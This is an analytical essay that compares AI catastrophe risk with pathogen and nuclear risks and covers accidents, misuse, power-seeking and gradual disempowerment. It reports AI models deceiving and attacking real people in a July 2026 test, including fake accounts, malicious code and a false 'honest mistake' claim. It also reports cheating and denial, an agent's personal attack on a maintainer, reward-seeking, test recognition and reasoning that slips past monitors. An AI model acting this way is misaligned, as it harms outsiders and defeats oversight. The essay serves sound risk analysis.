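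Tests can miss such aims because they are short and leave out unusual situations, or because the system recognises a test and behaves better than usual. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using and monitoring the model. Long tasks on a live network were hard to reproduce in that time.

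Developers and customers usually give AI systems access to computers, since an assistant that can't run code or send messages is much less useful. A system therefore rarely needs to break in. People can easily correct a system while they control the computers it runs on and can manage without it. This becomes harder if the system has copied itself elsewhere, or if banks, hospitals and armies have come to depend on it.

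The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. If each of these chances were 50%, the total would be about 3%. The steps are closely linked, so treating them as unrelated can easily produce a much smaller number. A system capable of enormous damage is more likely to recognise a test, and people give more access to systems that have passed.

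A leak is a different kind of accident, in which a system gets out before its developers decide to release it. In 2026 several Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. Correct network settings would have prevented the leaks. Anthropic first reported three such incidents and later counted four. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes them from an incident in which British testers allowed internet access on purpose.

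### Laboratory leaks and nuclear false alarms

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended by itself.

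By contrast, the influenza strain that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 spread around the world but was mild. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although flu viruses normally change a lot in 25 years, so it had probably been stored in a freezer in the meantime. Scientists still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial that went wrong. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. Most older people had immunity from the 1950s, which they would not have had against a new virus.

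In 2014, the American public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated from US records that a high-security laboratory has about a 0.2% chance per year of infecting a worker. They thought an infection with a virulent and highly transmissible flu virus would have a 5 to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1% per year that a laboratory working with such a virus starts a pandemic.

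Nuclear false alarms have been much more common. Between 1977 and 1984 the US warning system produced about 1,150 signals that officers had to assess as possible attacks, nearly three a week. In the best-known Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused warning satellites to signal that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more missiles.

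| | What goes wrong first | What else a global catastrophe requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | A germ infects a laboratory worker or gets outside | It spreads easily, kills many of the people it infects, and outruns quarantine and vaccines |
| Nuclear weapons | Sensors or computers report an attack that isn't happening | Officers believe the report, a leader orders a launch, and the other side fires back |
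| AI | A system with unintended aims passes its tests | It has the ability and access to do worldwide harm, acts on its aims, and people can't stop it in time |

An accidental nuclear war would require the fewest new developments, because the missiles are already in place and one mistaken decision could launch them. An AI accident would require a system that can do harm worldwide, and no system has yet done so.

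In other respects, an AI accident could become a catastrophe more easily. A virus has to infect people one by one, whereas a company can deliver the same flawed model to millions of customers in a day. A misaligned AI system might also behave well while people were inspecting it and obstruct them when they tried to correct it. Checking a false alarm against radar does not make it harder to detect, and the same is true of inspecting anthrax spores. Bostrom's safeguards against nanotechnology accidents work because a badly built robot would not try to get round them.

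### Why accidents might deserve priority

Governments deter attackers by threatening punishment, and companies screen customers to keep dangerous tools from people with bad intentions. Neither measure does much to prevent harm that nobody intends. Any developer with sufficiently capable systems could cause an AI catastrophe, even if the developer and its customers mean well.

The chance of a serious accident rises with the number of developers. Suppose 20 developers each have a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, and their accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is about 18%. If the most careful developer removes its own risk completely, the total falls only to 17%. The real risks would not be independent, because developers train their systems in similar ways and copy one another's methods. This makes several accidents from the same cause more likely, but also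 means one good safety technique could help everybody.

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five advanced models in a British test cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside any laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of free software rejected an autonomous AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed.

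The argument for focusing on AI because it could cause a catastrophe without anyone's ill will has two weaknesses. First, threats can still work on careless people, since a developer who expects to be penalised for an accident will probably test more thoroughly. Second, pathogens can also leak without ill will, so the argument favours preventing accidents in general. Anyone who puts AI accidents ahead of pathogen accidents has to show that AI accidents are more likely, worse or more neglected.

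### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026 an AI system deceived and attacked real people while trying to complete a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had asked seven models to hack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

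In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model then concluded that the target network took software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It got round the site's sign-up checks, submitted a malicious change and emailed the maintainer to urge approval. When an outsider warned that the code was dangerous, Mythos 5 called it an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it and then tried to put the malicious part back. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

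AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment. But the actions began on 25 July and AISI didn't notice them until 28 July. It noticed them then only because general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI concluded that in several cases the actions failed only because people were vigilant.

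The testers had provided the internet connection, so the incident was not an escape. Some runs had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behavior.

The most innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. It did refer to the people it attacked as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue, with software simulating the internet.

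Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet with only about four additions, when the researchers stopped and asked it about the situation, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would hurt real people. A lack of information therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

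Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, the model often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Such reasoning makes oversight harder. After an earlier incident, Anthropic judged that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

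AISI also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 in 8%. The rates for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were 0.3% and zero.

The low figures might mean that Anthropic had fixed the problem. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI is less sure, because the newer models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned the possibility in only 2% of samples. The high figures are uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that its results were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

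Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Before the incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behaviour and better aligned than other developers' models. It also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals. The tests had therefore revealed the type of problem but not how far the model would go. In AISI's later scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8.

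The rate of nine runs in 43 doesn't show how often such things happen in ordinary use, because the task was to break into computers and the filters were off. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely similar behaviour is elsewhere. The incident shows that a model can deceive real people to finish a task although nobody told it to, but not that a model would or could keep going towards a worldwide disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. A failed attack on one software project is compatible with both claims. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence for the second claim.

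### Training a model to please its grader

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) were able to study OpenAI's o3 at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader scores the results. They wanted to know whether o3 was learning to do what its developers intended or to do whatever it believed the grader would reward, which they call reward-seeking.

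Ordinary tests cannot easily distinguish an honest model from a reward-seeking one, because both tell the truth if the grader rewards honesty. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same version of o3 on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a copy did what the grader supposedly rewarded, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

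| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when they said it rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so it was already behaving much as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty after reading the opposite documents seems to have depended on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

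In 14 programming tests about trivial matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, o3 also sided more with the grader against users or developers as training went on. The strength of this trend varied between tests. Its preferences between users and developers, with no grader involved, changed comparatively little. A separate experiment used a smaller model that had learned to cheat on tests for a higher score. That model shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

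All the versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the 87% was not measured on a commercially available product. The researchers also found that models sometimes recognise the set-up as a test. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the user's preferred style, a response that would make a reward-seeker look harmless.

The results matter for the accident route because they concern both of its first two steps. Training can produce a model that behaves well because good behaviour scores well, and the usual remedy of testing it in more situations may not reveal this motive. Punishing each failure could teach the model more about what graders reward. A reward-seeking model is not necessarily dangerous. It might write good code and answer questions honestly while somebody is checking, but its behaviour when nobody is checking, or when the checker is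 easy to fool, is much harder to predict.

### Whether capable systems would seek power

Most accounts of an AI takeover add a further claim, which is that a system with almost any aim would find power useful and so would try to get it. Money, computers and protection from being switched off help with making paperclips and with curing cancer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this into a well-known argument about the period up to 2070, in six claims:

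- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- This continues until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave these claims probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplied together, these give a probability of about 5% that all six are true.

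Thorstad thinks the claim about power-seeking needs much more support, because the leading arguments establish only that power is useful, and a catastrophe requires systems that seek it to an extreme degree. Agents have several aims at once, so they may not pursue power even if it would help with many of them. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does want some power may still not want enough to ruin humanity, just as most people are glad to receive a salary but very few try to rule the world.

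Thorstad argues that the usual evidence of misalignment does not show that AI would cause a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He adds that the systems that collected keys or tipped over bricks were very simple, whereas language models have learned a great deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed mathematically that most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, but Thorstad argues that this does not show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

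If accepting this criticism meant lowering Carlsmith's 65% for power-seeking to 5%, and the other five figures stayed the same, the product of all six would fall from 5% to 0.4%.

The AISI experiments weaken one part of Thorstad's case. Mythos 5 also gave the right moral answer when asked, then carried out the attack when it returned to its task, so a model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it will do on a long and difficult job. The stronger part of his case survives, because nothing in the incident suggests that Mythos 5 sought power beyond the accounts, access and allies that would help it finish a hacking challenge.

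Supporters of the power-seeking argument can also reply that Thorstad demands too much proof. He examines whether a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know that this particular system won't, and a 1% chance that it will could be a good reason to wait. So the disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad has shown that nobody has proved the danger likely, but it may still not be negligible.

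### Whether a misaligned superintelligence would trade

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) accepts much of what Thorstad disputes. He assumes a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare, and asks whether it would gain more by robbing people or by trading with them.

In his simplest model, the system needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. It can buy the zinc and gain *E*, or steal it and gain *S* if nobody punishes the theft. If people do punish it, the system loses *P*. Unpunished theft is the system's best outcome and punished theft is its worst, so *S* > *E* > −*P*. People lose *C* by punishing the theft and *H* by accepting it. If *C* is smaller than *H*, they will punish it. The system can predict this, so it buys the zinc. If *C* is larger than *H*, people won't punish the theft, so the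 system steals the zinc.

Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. Suppose the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has rivals, and people can move to a rival's territory. If it took everything, the people who produce what it wants would leave, so it takes less.

If people cannot leave, the value the system places on future income protects them. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. A system that takes all 100 leaves them to starve and gets nothing afterwards, while one that takes 40 a year can continue indefinitely. If the system values each year's goods at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the steady income is worth 40 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 100 whenever *d* is above 0.6. A system that discounts the future by less than 40% a year would therefore keep people alive and productive.

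Even a system with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't impose credible punishments, they have nowhere to go, and the system is short-sighted.

Thompson's argument is a good answer to the claim that a powerful, misaligned AI must cause extinction, but it works less well against existential risk in the wider sense. A superintelligence that ruled forever, took 40% of everything and allowed no change would keep people alive while permanently curtailing their potential. Thompson himself describes the outcome, if the superintelligence has no rivals, as rule by a rational autocrat.

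The argument also depends on people producing something that the superintelligence can't get with fewer resources by other means. Feeding people takes land and energy. If machines could use the same land and energy to produce 150 units instead of people's 100, even a very patient system would gain by replacing people. A system trying to avoid punishment could also remove people's ability to punish it instead of trading honestly, but Thompson's simplest model allows only honest trade.

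### Losing control gradually

Thorstad and Thompson both consider an AI system that might take power or resources from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could also lose control without any such act. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have practical reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Those reasons would weaken if AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the state's revenue and fought its wars. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend little on taxes from their citizens and give them little say in government.

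Each step toward an unintended catastrophe could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because the old managers were slower, and its competitors have to do the same. A ministry lets AI draft its regulations, and within a few years nobody on the staff understands them well enough to object. No system has to be hostile or seek power, and each may be doing exactly what its owner asked. The outcome would still be an accident, but better alignment of individual systems might not prevent it.

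This reply avoids Thorstad's objection because it doesn't assume that AI systems pursue power. It also poses a problem for Thompson's argument that a superintelligence would spare people for what they produce, because the trouble in a gradual loss of control begins when people's work is no longer worth much to anyone.

The argument that people could gradually lose influence to AI also has weaknesses. A slow change leaves decades in which people can notice it and respond. Citizens would still have votes and property rights, and governments could tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues worry that before people saw the danger, they would lose the influence they need to defend those arrangements. That is possible, but countries have also extended rights to children and retired people who produce little, so economic usefulness is not the only thing that protects people.

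Ord's rule of thumb is to give earlier attention to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. A gradual loss of control might be soon, but it is neither sudden nor sharp. People who fear it more than a sudden takeover will also want different work done. Better tests and stronger safeguards could stop a misaligned system from seizing power, but they would do little to keep elections, taxes and courts responsive to people whose labour nobody needs.

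## Catastrophes from AI that somebody intends

Misuse requires a person or group with a motive to do great harm, the ability to do it, and access to the necessary tools. Removing any one of these prevents the attack. AI changes ability and access a great deal, but probably changes motive only a little.

### Motive, ability and access

Very few people want to kill everyone, but some have tried to kill large numbers of people. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attracted more than 10,000 recruits between 1987 and the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. It predicted an apocalypse that only its members would survive. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders decided to bring the apocalypse about, and set up secret programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens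 of people and affected thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. Aum had the motive, the money and some expertise, but was not competent enough to carry out its plans. Nielsen fears that AI could supply that competence to similar groups.

Most hostile groups want money, secrets or influence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to leave those goals much as they are. According to its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make such groups faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. However, greater ability can also affect motive. A government that would never attack a rival at even odds might do so if AI made victory look easy.

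An attacker's ability depends on knowledge, practical skill, time and helpers. AI can provide much of the knowledge, and AI agents can replace some of the helpers, who might have lost their nerve or gone to the police. AI helps less with practical skill. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that a biological attack takes laboratory experience and equipment that most people who would benefit from AI advice can't get. They expect this barrier to fall if AI systems become able to do the physical work.

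Companies limit access by training their models to refuse dangerous requests and by closing suspicious accounts. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and ten in a row may get the account closed, so monitoring matters as well as refusals.

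Refusals and monitoring offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately and train it further to remove its refusals. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A company that keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards may therefore delay wider access to it by only a few months, although AISI warns that future open models may not match the latest jumps in ability so quickly.

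Recent attacks suggest how much access matters. In September 2026 the NCSC's David Chismon argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which companies were repairing their software. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but they were doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

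### From one attacker to a hundred

Suppose that only one person in the world is willing and able to attempt a catastrophic attack, and that this person has a 1% chance of succeeding each year. Now suppose that wider access to AI raises the number of such attackers to a hundred, all acting independently. Each has a 99% chance of failing, so the chance that they all fail in a given year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the risk that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, with *n* attackers who each have a chance *p* of success, the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

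Small changes to the assumptions have a large effect on the result:

| Invented case | Chance that at least one attacker succeeds within a year |
|---|---|
| One attacker with a 1% chance | 1% |
| A hundred independent attackers with a 1% chance each | 63% |
| The same hundred, after better defences halve each one's chance | 39% |
| Five independent attackers with a 1% chance each, because only five people are willing | 5% |
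| One attacker with a 1% chance and 99 with a 0.01% chance each | 2% |
| A hundred attackers who all rely on the same weakness, which has a 1% chance of existing | 1% |

The 63% depends most on the assumption that the 99 newcomers are as capable as the original attacker. People who need AI's help to attempt an attack will usually be less skilled, less well funded and more likely to make a mistake that gets them caught. If each newcomer is a hundred times less likely to succeed, all 99 together only double the risk posed by the original attacker alone. But AI could also narrow the gap in skill.

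Whether attackers succeed or fail independently matters almost as much. If they all rely on the same weakness and it doesn't exist, they all fail. Attackers who use the same AI model may well get similar plans from it, which would link their chances of success just as shared training methods link developers' accidents.

Wider access also can't turn people who don't want to harm anyone into attackers. The number of attackers grows a hundredfold only if, for each one operating now, another 99 people want to attack but lack the means. Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people exist, but nobody knows how many, and an estimate of the risk from small groups depends heavily on that number.

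### The December 2026 network test

AISI's latest hacking test is the best recent evidence about ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The models had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

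| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. Models had improved quickly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a smaller, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

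AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so members of the public could not have obtained the same attack just by asking. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on.

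AISI thinks the models could also do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding them. It did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, which matters most for misuse by small groups. The models would let an expert who could already break into such a network do so faster, and they might give a beginner an ability that once took years to learn.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model partly on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the highest category, "Elite". The best-protected targets may therefore still be out of its reach.

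The AISI test measured what the models can do for somebody who already has full access. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, and no company could then withdraw access. Breaking into one company would still be far from threatening humanity. To do that, an attacker would have to shut down essential services in many countries at once and keep them down, or use stolen information to do something far worse.

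### States and the seizure of power

States have had the means to cause a global catastrophe for decades. They hold back mainly because they fear retaliation and because most governments want to rule people rather than kill them. AI could weaken the fear of retaliation if a government came to believe that it could disable a rival's weapons before the rival responded, or attack without anyone proving who was responsible.

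State attacks can also spread much further than intended. NotPetya, destructive software that Western governments attribute to Russia's military, struck Ukraine in 2017. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that it did about $10 billion of damage. Its makers designed it to keep the damage within Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world.

A group could also use AI to seize power without killing many people. Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers who will obey orders, officials who will keep the government running and workers who will not strike. These people can refuse, and coups often fail because they do. A leader whose AI systems could do this work would need far fewer people to cooperate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a small group with sole control of an obedient superhuman system could dominate everyone else, and they doubt that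 anyone can be trusted with so much power. The group need not have developed the system, since a government might force the developers to hand over control.

AI might also make such a regime harder to remove. Dictatorships have often ended when the security services changed sides, citizens revolted or a foreign army invaded. Automated surveillance and policing would make defections and revolts less likely, and a large military lead would protect against invasion. A regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe, but forecasts that count only deaths, such as those from the 2022 tournament, leave it out.

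The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about a much milder outcome than a permanent world dictatorship. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. Four or five authoritarian states might still be rivals, and any of them might become democratic again. Seizing the whole world would probably require one group to get far ahead in AI and stay there, which is much harder if several countries have similar systems.

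### Nielsen's case that power is the basic danger

Nielsen thinks the debate has focused too much on whether an AI system will turn on its makers. In his view, the danger comes from the power that superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever wields it. He insists he is not claiming that AI takeover is implausible or that only misuse matters.

He begins by observing that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped people develop semiconductors and modern medicine, but it also helped them build nuclear weapons. People could not have gained the benefits without also bringing the harmful knowledge within reach. A superintelligence that discovered new cures and materials would therefore also come close to discovering new ways to destroy things.

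Some of those discoveries might be what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill nearly everyone. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at least one exists. Nobody knows of one today. If one exists, superintelligence might find it centuries before people would have, and might then put it within reach of many people who could never have found it themselves.

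Nielsen thinks that training AI systems to refuse harmful requests gives unstable protection, because it can't prevent somebody else from building a system without those limits. People disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies, open-source developers and some idealists will want unrestricted systems. It is also easier to build a system designed only to find the truth than one that does so within limits everyone agrees on.

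Nielsen concludes that much work on alignment could do harm overall. It reduces some risks, but it also makes AI more reliable and so more profitable, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities. Meanwhile, preventing dangerous technologies from spreading earns little money, so too few people do it.

One objection is that Nielsen's argument is really about science, not AI. He agrees, and says that superintelligence matters because it would speed science up so much. This complicates ranking the risks, because if the basic danger is a world with cheap means of destruction, then screening orders for dangerous DNA or stockpiling protective equipment may address it better than work on AI systems.

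Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and that defenders will have superintelligence too. Societies have banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, for example, and limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen accepts that this approach works for most inventions, but thinks institutions may be too slow if abilities improve suddenly. Even experts can be surprised. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser who knew a lot about explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

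Present evidence cannot settle whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because the answer depends on what nobody has yet discovered. Nielsen acknowledges this. He thinks the hypothesis is probably true, while an acquaintance he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely, and they traced the difference to their instincts and backgrounds. The hypothesis alone is also not enough to support his criticism of alignment work. Defenders would need alignment to use superintelligence to find vaccines and repair software, because the systems would have to do what they ask.

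### When obedience helps the wrong person

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine a related problem in more detail. A misaligned superhuman system might take power from humanity, but if the system reliably does what its users or designers want, a malicious person could use it to take power instead. That reliability matters because a plan to conquer the world has many steps, and nobody can carry it out with a system that keeps pursuing other goals.

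The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that this trade-off follows from the meaning of alignment, since a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because a system could in principle be aligned with everybody whose interests matter and would then refuse to serve one group at the expense of another. They treat the trade-off as an empirical question about the methods developers use.

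Most of those methods can serve any purpose. Companies commonly use ratings of language models' answers to train the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Greater helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including attackers. Training for harmlessness makes it less useful to attackers, but clever instructions can often get round that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Designers can also use the same methods to give a well-behaved system malicious aims.

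The trade-off also depends on whether a system's aims change when its controllers' wishes change. Suppose a dictator seizes a company that has built a system to cure diseases. A system that permanently shares the original owners' aims would refuse to help the dictator, whereas one designed to follow whoever is in charge would obey. But if the original owners had made a mistake in setting the aims, they would want the second system, because they could correct it. Many safety researchers want systems to accept correction for this reason.

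Whether more reliable obedience is worth having therefore depends on how much it lowers the risk from misalignment and how much it raises the risk from misuse. Suppose a new training method halves the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, from 6% to 3%, but doubles the chance of one from misuse, from 2% to 4%. Assuming the two catastrophes can't both happen, the total risk falls from 8% to 7%. If the method instead tripled the misuse risk to 6%, the total would rise to 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

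Some improvements would avoid the trade-off. In July 2026, Mythos 5 showed a willingness to harm outsiders to finish a job. That trait makes accidents more likely and would also make a model more useful to criminals. Training a model to care about outsiders could reduce both risks, provided that attackers couldn't remove that concern with further training.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in measures outside the models, such as independent assessments before release, legal liability for harm, checks on customers' identities and less intense races between developers. None of these obviously reduces one risk by raising the other. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it gives attackers permanent access but also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few companies or governments to keep powerful AI to themselves.

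### Whether an AI-designed pathogen is an AI risk

If a terrorist used AI to design a virus and then released it, the catastrophe would belong under both AI and biology. The Lancet Commission counts AI-made biological weapons under malicious AI. A public-health agency might reasonably count the same attack as an engineered pandemic, because the agency would need the same vaccines and hospitals however the virus was designed.

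The choice of label can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the chance of a catastrophe over a century is 3% from AI without pathogens, 2% from pathogens designed with AI, and 2% from pathogens engineered without it:

| Where the AI-designed pathogens are counted | AI | Engineered pathogens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI only | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Under pathogens only | 3% | 4% | 7% |
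| Under both | 5% | 4% | 9% |

AI ranks first in one version and second in another, although the underlying risks are the same. Counting the overlap twice also overstates the total risk by two percentage points. Survey results can contain the same double counting if respondents answer separate questions about AI and pandemics and include AI-designed pandemics in both answers.

The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey disagreed about this overlap. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some who gave high shares argued in written comments that AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers from other sources would remain substantial on their own. If a forecaster counts every war in which generals use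 AI as an AI catastrophe, AI's share will approach 100%, but that figure is little help in deciding what to do.

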